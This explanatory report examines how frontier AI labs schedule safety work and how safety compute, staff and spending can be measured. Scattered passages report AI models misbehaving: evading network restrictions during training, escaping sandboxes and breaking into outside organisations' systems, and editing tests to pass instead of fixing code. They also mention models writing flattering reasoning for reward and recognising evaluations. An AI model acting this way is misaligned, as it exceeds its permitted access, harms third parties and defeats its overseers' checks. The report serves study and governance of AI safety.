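# Alignment as an afterthought: how frontier AI labs schedule safety work relative to capability work

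## What the criticism claims and where safety work falls in building a model

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what any model can do. The best-known Western ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, and their Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Critics accuse these companies of treating safety as an afterthought by putting capability first and giving safety whatever time, staff and computing power remain. Some of these critics have worked at the labs, including Jan Leike, who made this complaint when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024.

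The criticism combines several claims, and a lab may deserve one but not another. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a lab builds a model, because a flaw that is easy to fix early in development can be nearly impossible to fix months later.

Capability work is research and training meant to make models able to do more. Safety work is meant to make them less likely to cause serious harm. It includes testing for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, monitoring models in use, and safeguarding against misuse. Alignment is the part of safety work that tries to make a model's aims and behaviour what its developers and users intend. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, describes it as getting the AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), a catalogue of safeguards, lists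 alignment separately from staged release, later monitoring, and the engineering that constrains a model's behaviour. The distinction affects what a lab's figures include, since a headcount for "safety" may count people who build misuse filters, whom a headcount for "alignment" leaves out.

### From research to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, divides development into stages but warns that they overlap in practice, so the order below is a simplification. A companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that risks also cross from one stage to another.

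Work on a model begins with research, including small experiments, new algorithms, and decisions about size and design. At this stage, safety staff can already forecast what the planned model will be able to do and work out which safeguards must be in place before the model exists. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, urges labs to make such forecasts and to avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle. Early design choices can also determine how well anyone can oversee the model later. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before an answer. Pachocki explains that if customers never saw this reasoning, OpenAI would feel less pressure to train it to look acceptable, and the reasoning would remain useful for understanding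 what the model was doing. Reading it became OpenAI's main way of checking its alignment methods, though Pachocki reports that this method is growing less reliable.

Pretraining comes next. In this first and largest stage of training, the model learns from general data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Safety work here mostly involves deciding what data to remove, rewrite or add. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, argue that unsafe patterns learned at this stage are hard to remove afterwards. They filtered and rewrote harmful material, added examples of refusals, and cut the success rate of attacks on a small model from 38.8 to 8.4 percent. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that cleaning the data may not be enough, because models can pick up unsafe behaviour from harmless-looking text. It proposes inserting short safety reflections between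 the sentences of the training data.

Pretraining data about AI can still affect a model's behavior after post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on different text about AI. For one version, about 1 percent of the data was extra synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. Each version then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. Before post-training, the ordinary version chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, and the version with the extra documents did so 9 percent of the time. After identical post-training, and with a prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34 percent for the ordinary version and 9 percent for the other.

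These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect at a frontier lab is unknown. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of this base training captured most of the benefit, so a lab that thinks of it late would not have to restart training from scratch. This weakens the strongest form of the "too late" claim. But METR points out that once a lab has trained a model, somebody can steal the weights (the numbers that make up the model), and halting further training does not remove that risk.

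Post-training is the set of later training stages that shape a model's behaviour and skills. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs and penalises bad ones. Labs do much of their alignment training this way. Pachocki finds that rewarding behaviour that fits a written specification works well on average but can fail in situations the training did not cover. Labs also try to build on good tendencies from pretraining, but he thinks enough pressure to achieve very hard goals can teach a model to bend its good-sounding reasoning to suit the goal.

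Safety staff can also inspect the training tasks for loopholes that reward cheating, and watch the model's behaviour during training. Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report published with the model) that the model got around network restrictions and reached the internet in about 0.01 percent of training episodes, usually to shortcut the task. If nobody reviews such behaviour in time, training can reinforce it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that unreviewed problems can pass into a model's weights, into datasets and into later training. It cites Anthropic's admissions that its screening missed some bad training tasks before the model trained on them, and that a technical error made rewards depend partly on the model's private reasoning in 8 percent of episodes. The reward error may teach a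 model to write reasoning that looks good, and the surest fix is to retrain from an earlier saved copy.

The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the lab, often before outsiders have tested it or the public can use it. At OpenAI, this use now feeds directly back into research. Fortune (2026) reported in September that agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) handle much of the troubleshooting that several internal teams used to do, while people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. Safety work at this stage means limiting what the model can reach and monitoring what it does, but it cannot undo the model's past actions. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, during internal testing and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI's monitors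 were not running on those tests. They also describe containment failures at Meta and Anthropic. Anthropic had left its test machines connected to the internet, and its models compromised three outside organisations.

METR says labs should at least test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment check before staff could use the model as an agent. Earlier models had gone into internal use as soon as a version looked ready on the tests run during training. The check missed the most worrying behaviour, which was found only in later, monitored use.

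Some testing happens throughout development, but outside testers have mostly been given access shortly before release. During their evaluation window, the time they have with a model before a decision about it, they can measure dangerous capabilities, look for ways around the safeguards and recommend a delay. The model itself is much harder to change by then, so a late finding is more likely to lead to a new filter than a different model. Test results can also mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour in the world, and notes that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

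What a lab can fix after release depends on how it released the model. If the model runs on the lab's own servers, the lab can watch for misuse, tighten its filters, and retrain or withdraw the model. If the lab has published the weights, as DeepSeek and Mistral do, it cannot recall them, and users can remove safeguards more easily, so the lab has to do the important safety work before release.

### What would count as evidence

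Safety engineers make a similar criticism. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety cases for AI (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) concentrate on the decision to deploy. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because test flights went well. But they are criticizing published research on safety cases, and a lab may do more in private than that research describes. To judge an actual lab, it helps to break "afterthought" into four questions.

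Dated records are the best evidence of when a lab does safety work. They support the criticism if they show that the first tests for dangerous capabilities came after staff were already using the model widely, or after executives had fixed the launch date. The criticism is weaker if data filters and test plans existed before pretraining and results reached people who could still change the training run. The publication date of a safety report doesn't show when the work was done, since a lab may publish at launch what it found months earlier.

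How much a lab gives to safety work can be measured in people and research compute, the computing power it uses to develop models rather than serve customers. A small safety share that shrinks while the total grows would support the criticism, as would safety researchers waiting for chips that capability teams get at once. A steady or rising share would count against it, unless the lab has simply relabelled other work as safety. Nobody has established what the right share is, and a lab that publishes no figure has given no evidence either way.

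Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) criticizes an arrangement in which outside evaluators can test a model but the company has no obligation to listen. Findings that executives heard and overruled would support the charge that safety work can't stop anything. To refute it, a lab would need to show that a named person has the authority to halt a training run or a release, and that using this authority has at least once set the lab back. A written rule is weaker evidence because it shows only intent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that, as of late 2025, both OpenAI and Meta had safety frameworks (published policies on which capabilities trigger which safeguards) that named a level of risk at which development stops. The absence of any halts is also hard to interpret, because a lab that has never stopped anything may never have had a good reason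 to.

The charge that safety is an afterthought looks right if each of a lab's safeguards follows an accident or a scandal. OpenAI widened its monitoring rules to cover more training and testing after the Hugging Face break-in, as Charnock and colleagues record. One such case proves little, since airlines also learn from crashes, but a pattern would support the charge. Safeguards triggered by a forecast or a preset threshold would count against it, and there are some. In 2025 several developers strengthened their safeguards without waiting for an attack, because they could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

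### Two labs with the same budget

Knowing how much a lab devotes to safety doesn't answer the other questions, as a hypothetical case shows. Labs A and B each use 5 percent of their research compute for safety and take nine months to build a model. Both mistakenly include some coding tasks in post-training that give full marks when the model edits the test instead of fixing the program.

Lab A's safety staff planned their checks before pretraining began. Two weeks into post-training, they find that the model edited tests in some of the episodes they sample. The head of safety uses their authority to halt the run. Engineers repair the tasks and resume training from a saved copy, and the mistake delays the run by three weeks.

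Lab B's safety staff spend most of those nine months on general research and get the model in the last week. They find the same cheating within two days. By then the habit has persisted through all of post-training, and programmers inside the lab have relied on the model for a month. The testers recommend retraining, which would take two months, but they can only advise, and the launch date is public. Management releases the model with an added monitor that flags edited tests.

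Both labs report 5 percent. Lab A's early start does not guarantee that it would catch every problem. If its staff had been sampling for the wrong thing, a week of intensive testing on the finished model might have caught what they missed.

### Where people disagree

Critics can cite the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group whose July safety index found that labs had weakened key commitments as their models grew stronger. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI (now SpaceXAI), DeepSeek and Mistral failing marks. *The perilous state of frontier AI* (2026) makes the related complaint that capabilities are outpacing the science meant to measure and control them.

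Others reply that some safety work has to come late because nobody can study a system before it exists. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), makes this argument about the models of 2023 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, though he now wants labs to slow down. This is a fair excuse for late discoveries, but not for using a model inside the lab before testing it.

A third camp rejects the contrast between safety and capability. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition has pushed labs to build better alignment tools. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that more capable models have also been better aligned, but finds the improvement too small given the higher stakes. Pachocki calls progress on alignment "very intertwined" with progress in general, citing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which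 trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method made models better behaved and also made the first AI assistants worth using. An auditor who counts it as safety work will report a much larger safety budget than one who counts it as capability work.

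## Measuring the share of computing power that goes to safety

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6 percent of its research compute during one week in July. No other frontier lab appears to have published a similar figure. Whether 6 percent is low depends partly on how Anthropic calculated it, because a lab can double or halve its reported safety share by changing what it counts, without changing how it uses its chips.

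Measuring the share of a lab's computing power that goes to safety requires logging what its chips did, sorting the jobs into safety work and everything else, and choosing a total to divide by and a period to cover. Ideally, an outsider also checks the result. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes policy proposals on AI, describes a way of doing most of this. The method is meant to let outsiders confirm that a lab has slowed its capability work, but the same records would help an auditor find out how much computing power went to safety.

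### Logging the work

Dean and Larsen want each lab to keep a database of all the computing it uses, measured in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). The entry for a research job would list its owner, the type of chip, the time, and the code and datasets. It would also link to any jobs or AI agents that the job started, and to any agent that started the job. When a model answers a customer, the log would record the account, the model, the amount of text, whether the exchange later goes into training, and the transcript, unless the lab has agreed to store none of the customer's data. Staff use of models would get a similar entry, with links to any research jobs the model launched. Each monitoring job would have a link to the work it monitors.

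The links are included because agents now launch research jobs themselves. Suppose a safety researcher asks an agent to find out why a model cheats on coding tasks, and the agent starts fifty training runs. The links let an auditor trace all fifty runs back to the researcher's question and see whether any were unrelated to it.

A log is only useful if it is complete. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that a company can get around nearly any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. Missing entries also distort the measured safety share. If the log shows 100 units of research compute, 6 of them for safety, the logged share is 6 percent. If another 20 units of capability training ran on rented machines outside the log, the true share is 5 percent.

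Some chips also do more work per hour than others, so Dean and Larsen convert hours to a common unit such as the "H100-equivalent", named after an Nvidia chip. Suppose safety researchers use 100 hours on H100s, while capability researchers use 900 hours on newer chips that each do the work of 2.5 H100s. Safety gets 10 percent of the raw hours, but after conversion it gets 100 of 2,350, or about 4 percent. If a lab gave its old chips to the safety team, raw hours would overstate safety's share. This is one reason to publish the conversion ratios, as Dean and Larsen want.

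### Deciding what counts

Sorting the jobs is much harder than logging them. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, cites work showing that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, because it depends on the work's purpose and results, and even genuine safety research can advance capability.

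Westover and Sheffield (2026) proposed a standard definition of capabilities activities in November, in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want to slow AI development by restricting the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, so they need a rule that companies can't easily argue their way around. The most robust rule they can think of is to count everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity, with exceptions that include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development".

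Westover and Sheffield would allow exceptions because a company under a limit could put its remaining compute into safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. They would consider dropping the exceptions for narrow safety work, narrow product development or both if people found the exceptions too hard to judge.

Westover and Sheffield require that cutting the compute covered by their definition of capability work would slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel or rearrange their work to escape it. They also require that reasonable experts largely agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities. They would rather count harmless work as capability work than miss real capability work, and they are not much concerned with how small jobs are classified. They acknowledge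 that their definition won't perfectly track what improves capabilities.

Dean and Larsen define capability compute more bluntly, as any compute with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety. They list experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models internally to support any of these. They concede that the term is hard to define crisply and that there are many edge cases.

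Both definitions are better suited to limiting capability work than to measuring safety work. They count doubtful cases as capability work, which understates the safety share. An auditor also can't get the safety share by subtracting capability compute from the total, because the remainder includes narrow product development as well as safety work.

Whether training on human feedback counts as alignment or capability work can depend on the rule. An auditor who classifies work by purpose could call it alignment, since it makes the model better behaved. Under Dean and Larsen's test it is capability work, because it makes the model more useful. Westover and Sheffield's preference for false positives supports the same classification, since hardly anyone would call the main training of a commercial assistant "narrow".

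Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is easier to classify at first, because a job that only examines a finished model is about as narrow as safety work gets. But if researchers discover a wasteful pattern and engineers use that discovery to train the next model more cheaply, the original job has also improved capabilities, which nobody could have known when it ran. A workable rule would count the original study as safety and the later training experiments as capability.

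Most security work uses little computing power. Protecting model weights takes skilled people and careful procedures but few AI chips, so Westover and Sheffield would treat it as negligible. Some security work uses more, such as running hundreds of existing agents to search the lab's own systems for vulnerabilities. This could reasonably count as safety because it makes no model more capable. Training a model to be better at finding vulnerabilities is capability work, even if the lab only wants it for defence.

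Monitoring is safety work, though most of it isn't research. Dean and Larsen log it as its own type and list misuse classifiers on a separate line in their disclosure. An auditor can sort monitors by what they check. Those that check customers' conversations belong with the computing power used to serve customers, and those that check agents working on the next model belong with research. If a lab counts its customer monitors as safety but leaves the computing power used to serve customers out of the denominator, it will report too high a share.

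Some safety research also makes models more useful. If a lab trains a model to fix the program instead of editing the tests, the model becomes more honest and better at programming. Dean and Larsen's test counts all such research as capability work. It also counts data filtering as capability work, so a lab that removed dangerous material from its training data, as Maini and colleagues did, might get no credit for it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) addresses a closely related problem, how to count the compute used to develop a model. It recommends accounting that is hard to game but doesn't discourage responsible risk management. A strict rule can discourage it, because a lab with a limit on capability compute would have a reason to cut the alignment training that counted against the limit.

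Under a loose rule for what counts as safety work, a lab can honestly report very different shares. Suppose a lab spends 4 of its 100 units of research compute on dangerous-capability tests and interpretability, 2 on monitoring its internal agents, 10 on training with human feedback, and 84 on everything else. Its safety share is 4 percent if only the tests and interpretability count, 6 percent with monitoring, and 16 percent with human feedback as well. Readers would learn more if the lab listed the 10 units for human feedback separately, as work that serves both safety and capability, and let them decide whether to count it.

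### Choosing what to divide by

Gan's model starts from a hypothetical lab that gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. No lab has reported these figures. Safety gets 5 percent of this lab's total compute, but about 9 percent of its research compute (5 divided by 55). Two labs that divide their compute identically could therefore report different safety shares if one counts all compute and the other counts only research.

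Dean and Larsen's illustration of a lab that has not slowed down gives an even wider range. Capability research takes 64 percent of compute, non-capability research 4 percent and misuse classifiers 4 percent. Serving customers takes 19 percent, and customer traffic that later feeds into training takes another 2 percent. The last 7 percent is idle (spare machines, downtime and new racks not yet in use). If, for simplicity, all the non-capability research is treated as safety work, safety gets 4 percent of all compute and about 6 percent of research compute. Counting the classifiers as both safety work and research raises the second figure to 11 percent.

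Research compute is usually the better total for judging whether safety is an afterthought, because it doesn't depend on customer demand. If the customers of Gan's lab doubled their use and the lab bought more chips to serve them, safety's share of all compute would fall from 5 percent to 3.4 percent, even though the lab's research hadn't changed. Safety's share of research compute would stay at 9 percent.

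Total compute is still useful to know, because a lab that serves few customers and puts nearly everything into research could report that a respectable share of its research compute goes to safety while it builds stronger models very fast. Trends need careful interpretation for a similar reason. In Gan's scenario, a lab's compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share for safety supports twice as much safety research after half a year, but capability research doubles too.

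Public pledges and proposals for safety spending are shares of different totals. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent applied to the compute it had secured by that date. Bengio and colleagues asked in 2024 for at least a third of research budgets, which also cover salaries. Neither number can be compared with Anthropic's 6 percent without a conversion.

### Choosing the period

Measuring safety's share of compute over a single week can mislead because a lab's total use rises and falls with its training runs. Suppose a lab uses 6 units on safety every week. If its research compute totals 150 units while it trains a large new model and falls to 60 when the run ends, safety's share rises from 4 percent to 10 percent, though the safety researchers might not notice any difference.

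According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to deploy for two weeks in August 2026, while it hardened its research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. A measurement of OpenAI's safety share during those two weeks would probably have been well above its normal level.

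Regular reporting avoids most of the problems with relying on a single week's figure. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, covering all the compute used since the last one. With a year of these, a reader could see how safety's share changes during a large run and whether it rises before a release. A regular schedule also stops a lab from choosing which week to publish after seeing the results.

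### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic published its estimate on 17 September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, safety work took about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, and AI-driven research took about 12 percent.

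The total is therefore research compute, which leaves out serving customers. The two percentages can't be added because one measures what the work was for and the other who was driving it, so an agent running a safety experiment could count toward both. The post also included a different measure of AI's role. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, and EconoTimes dates that part of the study to August. This figure doesn't measure safety's share.

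*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic set out its methods so that other labs could use them. EconoTimes gives the 6 percent figure without saying whether it includes training on human feedback or the monitoring of internal agents. An auditor should check Anthropic's method for how it classifies both before comparing the figure with any other, because in the 100-unit example above those two choices changed the safety share from 4 percent to 16 percent.

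The measurement covers only one week. Anthropic published the figure two months later, so it knew the result before it chose to publish, and outsiders can't tell whether the week was typical. The timing doesn't suggest that Anthropic picked a flattering week, and a company seeking praise would be unlikely to pick 6 percent. Anthropic also says it would expect its measurements to shift if labs coordinated on slowing down. Reuters reports that the company will publish them regularly, which should eventually show how much the share varies.

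### Does safety research need less compute?

Anthropic qualified its estimate by saying that safety research needs less compute than frontier training. If so, 6 percent might be all the compute its safety researchers could use.

Some safety research plausibly needs less computing power than capability work. Once a lab has trained a frontier model, safety researchers can study it without paying to train it again. They can also do a good deal of research on small models, as Tice and colleagues did, which costs very little by a frontier lab's standards.

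But much capability research also uses little compute. Engineers test new algorithms on small models before starting a large run. To be fair, safety experiments should be compared with capability experiments, which an auditor can do by excluding the big training runs from the total. Suppose a lab has 100 units of research compute and uses 60 to train its next frontier models and 40 for experiments, including 6 for safety. Safety then gets 6 percent of research compute and 15 percent of the compute for experiments. If experiments used 90 units instead, the same 6 units would be under 7 percent of them, and the size of frontier training would explain very little of the low share. Anthropic could do much to support its caveat by publishing this split.

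Some safety work also takes a lot of compute, and a lab that avoids this work will find that safety needs little compute. Testing whether Tice and colleagues' result holds in frontier models, for instance, might require training one more than once. Retraining a flawed model from an earlier saved copy can take a large part of the compute used in the original run. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the compute needed for the work it covers.

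The amount of compute that safety work needs can't fully explain its share, because safety competes with other uses for the same chips. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. The company also says that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. Because chips are scarce, the 6 percent share partly reflects decisions about which uses get them.

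How much another unit of compute would achieve is a separate question. In Gan's model, the answer depends on how much safety progress would happen without dedicated compute, a value Gan has to assume. If a lot would, extra chips would add relatively little. An auditor can look for more modest evidence in the queue for chips. Short waits for safety teams and few refused requests would support Anthropic's caveat.

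### What 6 percent might be worth

The research group Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on research compute in 2025 at $4.1 billion, and 6 percent of that is roughly $246 million. On Epoch AI's other figures for the year, that amount would be 3.6 percent of Anthropic's spending on all compute and 2.5 percent of its total expenses.

However, the 6 percent comes from one week in July 2026, while the $4.1 billion covers all of 2025. Anthropic's safety share may have been quite different in 2025, and its spending may have grown since. If compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, Anthropic would have had about four times as much in July 2026 as in mid-2025. At unchanged prices, 6 percent of that compute would cost close to $1 billion a year.

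The $4.1 billion is uncertain. Epoch AI took it from press reports of Anthropic's spending on model training, which it treated as the cost of research compute, and it calls its estimates for Anthropic "somewhat speculative". A safety team running on older, cheaper chips would also account for a smaller share of the money than of the chip-hours. The $246 million is therefore only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Anthropic's safety compute probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, provided the share was anywhere near 6 percent that year.

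Epoch AI's breakdown also covers two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for running models | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| All expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
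| Research as a share of compute spending | 60% | 79% | 95% |

The breakdown has no line for safety at any of the three companies, but it shows how much comparisons between labs depend on whether safety is measured as a share of research compute or of all compute spending. If each company gave 6 percent of its research compute to safety, that would be 3.6 percent of all compute spending at Anthropic and 5.7 percent at Z.ai, because Z.ai spends a much smaller share of its compute budget on running models.

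### What other labs have disclosed

No comparable figure seems to exist for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI or the Chinese labs. Any of them may give safety a larger or smaller share than 6 percent, and a board member or regulator who wants to know will have to ask the lab.

OpenAI's 20 percent for monitoring comes closest to measuring safety's share of compute. Heath (2026), who interviewed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explains that the figure applies only to the inference compute being monitored (inference means running a model rather than training it), not to all of OpenAI's internal inference. Converting it to a share of research compute requires knowing how much of that compute the monitors cover. If they covered a quarter, they would add 5 units to every 100, and monitoring would be just under 5 percent of the new total. If they covered a tenth, it would be about 2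 percent. Neither figure would include OpenAI's alignment research or its testing for dangerous capabilities.

In November, OpenAI's Pachocki also released the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text before any post-training. Anthropic's chief science officer followed with his own company's record. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share such data and that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The two records help outsiders see how fast pretrained models are improving, but they do not show how either lab divides its compute.

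### Checking the figure and catching a lab that games it

Wheatley reports that Anthropic argues compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That is fair for the total amount, since chips are large, expensive and easy to count. The purpose of a computing job is harder to verify, and Dean and Larsen expect much of the trouble there.

Under their plan, each lab would publish how it divided its compute, how it made and audited the estimate, its chip-conversion ratios, and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also estimate its own error rate. An independent auditor would verify all this. The lab would use both AI and people to classify its jobs, and would describe perhaps 30 of its non-capability projects, drawn at random with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute.

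The random draw reliably detects large-scale cheating but is a poor test for small-scale cheating. If a fifth of the compute a lab labels as non-capability is really capability work, the chance that 30 independent draws all miss it is 0.8^30, or about 0.1 percent. If only a twentieth is mislabelled, the chance is about 21 percent. Both figures assume that the auditor can recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which a lab trying to hide one would word carefully to avoid detection.

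Dean and Larsen worry most about two attacks: mislabelling work, and doing capability work on external compute, where it might not be logged. A lab could describe an experiment on more efficient training as a study of oversight, or move a team that improves coding skills into the safety department because it also reduces cheating. Neither attack requires an outright lie. Once a number matters to a company, managers can drift towards whatever makes it look better, and each new label can seem defensible by itself. Dean and Larsen therefore want each report to state explicitly that the company is doing neither.

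Dean and Larsen also want false statements to have consequences. At first the disclosures could go into the safety framework that large developers publish under SB 53, California's AI safety law. Later they should move to documents that carry real legal liability, such as the company's financial disclosures. Dean and Larsen expect this to prompt a good deal of internal checking, because a chief executive and board would want to be sure they weren't signing something untrue. They acknowledge that executives could still lie, or that staff could deceive the executives.

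Larsen and Dean say the basic version of their plan isn't robust enough when a lab has strong reasons to cheat. They think extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. They posted the proposal quickly on the AI Futures Project's blog because they considered the matter urgent, and added that they were "not very confident in any given detail".

An error of that size would be tolerable for their purpose. In their illustration, a lab that slows down cuts capability work, including the customer traffic that feeds into training, from 66 to 20 percent of its compute, and an auditor who was off by 6 points would still see the drop. But the error could be far too large for measuring safety work. If the 6 percent refers to all of a lab's compute, it is bigger than the 4 percent that the illustration gives to non-capability research. An auditor could then confirm that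 a lab had slowed down, but not whether its safety share was 2 percent or 8. To measure a category that small, the auditor would have to go through the safety projects one by one, starting with those that used the most compute.

Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams, and let them monitor figures like these. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, illustrates some of the difficulties. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions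 about risk and say where they rested on redacted material. An audit of compute may have the same problem, because the project descriptions that would let readers spot mislabelled work are also what a lab would least like its rivals to read.

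## Counting safety staff, departures and published research

Most labs publish nothing about how they divide their compute, so outsiders have instead counted how many people work on safety, how many of them quit, and how much of a lab's published research is about safety. These counts are easy to make but depend heavily on definitions.

### Headcount

The most widely repeated estimate comes from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she estimated that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 percent. Olson called the estimate rough, and Mentat notes that she did not disclose her counting method. Mentat also puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three,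 which would leave about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together.

OpenAI's figure of about 200 safety staff has the best source, which is testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's safety committee. He testified in May at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to the court report *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, Kolter's list of safety groups covered guardrails and testing, preparedness for catastrophic risks, alignment, the written specification of how models should behave, and investigations, so the figure includes a good deal besides alignment. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post critical of the labs, put OpenAI's total staff at about 4,500 in March, which would make the safety share 4.4 percent.

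A hypothetical lab with 4,000 employees shows how much the definition matters.

| Group | People | Running total | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 40 | 40 | 1% |
| Dangerous-capability testers and monitoring staff | 60 | 100 | 2.5% |
| Trust-and-safety staff, who deal with misuse of products | 140 | 240 | 6% |
| Security staff | 120 | 360 | 9% |
| Policy staff | 40 | 400 | 10% |

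The lab could truthfully report any of these shares. Counting security staff is defensible because stolen weights could do serious harm, but the same people also protect trade secrets and payroll. Policy staff may write safety frameworks or lobby against regulation. Trust-and-safety teams exist at any large internet company, and much of their work concerns fraud and spam. A board member who wants to know whether alignment is an afterthought should ask for the first two rows separately.

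A lab's safety share also depends on which staff are counted in the total. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks hiring, found that 16.6 percent of staff at six frontier labs work in recruiting and human resources, finance or law. If OpenAI matches that average, leaving those people out raises its safety share from 4.4 to 5.3 percent. SignalFire omitted Meta because LinkedIn does not list its AI staff separately from the rest of the company. No comparable safety headcount seems to exist for Meta or the Chinese labs.

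These figures also go out of date within months. Palazzolo's organisation chart *Anthropic*, published by The Information, put the company at around 3,000 employees in May 2026. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) put it at more than 5,000 by November. A safety team that stayed at 150 people would have dropped from 5 percent of the company to 3 percent. Anthropic also moved technical staff into safety work late in the year, so earlier counts of its safety teams are out of date.

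Full-time counts miss engineers who spend a day a week on safety. They also miss the AI agents that now run many of the experiments, so headcount is becoming a poorer guide to how much work gets done. Counts from different people are also rarely comparable. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the equivalent of 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety worldwide, up from 300 in 2022, with another 500 in non-technical roles. Olson's count of 373 may not cover the same jobs as the 600, so the difference of about 230 is not a reliable estimate of how many people work elsewhere.

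### Ratios of capability to safety spending

Published estimates of the ratio of capability to safety spending vary too widely to be a simple alternative to counting staff by job title. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* puts the ratio at roughly 100 to 1 or 150 to 1, while Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources* puts it at 10,000 to 1. The second estimate is roughly 70 to 100 times the first, so the two may not measure the same thing.

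The two ratios of capability spending to safety spending use different measures of safety spending. The lower ratio divides more than $100 billion a year of AI investment by $700 million to $1.25 billion of global safety spending. The higher ratio, 10,000 to 1, is based on $150 million to $400 million of annual funding for safety research. Dividing $100 billion by that smaller sum gives only about 250 to 1 or 670 to 1. To reach 10,000 to 1, capability spending would have to be between $1.5 trillion and $4 trillion a year.

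The smaller safety figure also probably leaves out most of what labs spend internally. Anthropic's safety compute alone would have cost about $246 million in 2025 if the 6 percent share from July 2026 had applied then, which is more than the bottom of the range. The $100 billion figure includes too much, because much AI investment pays for data centres that serve customers as well as train models.

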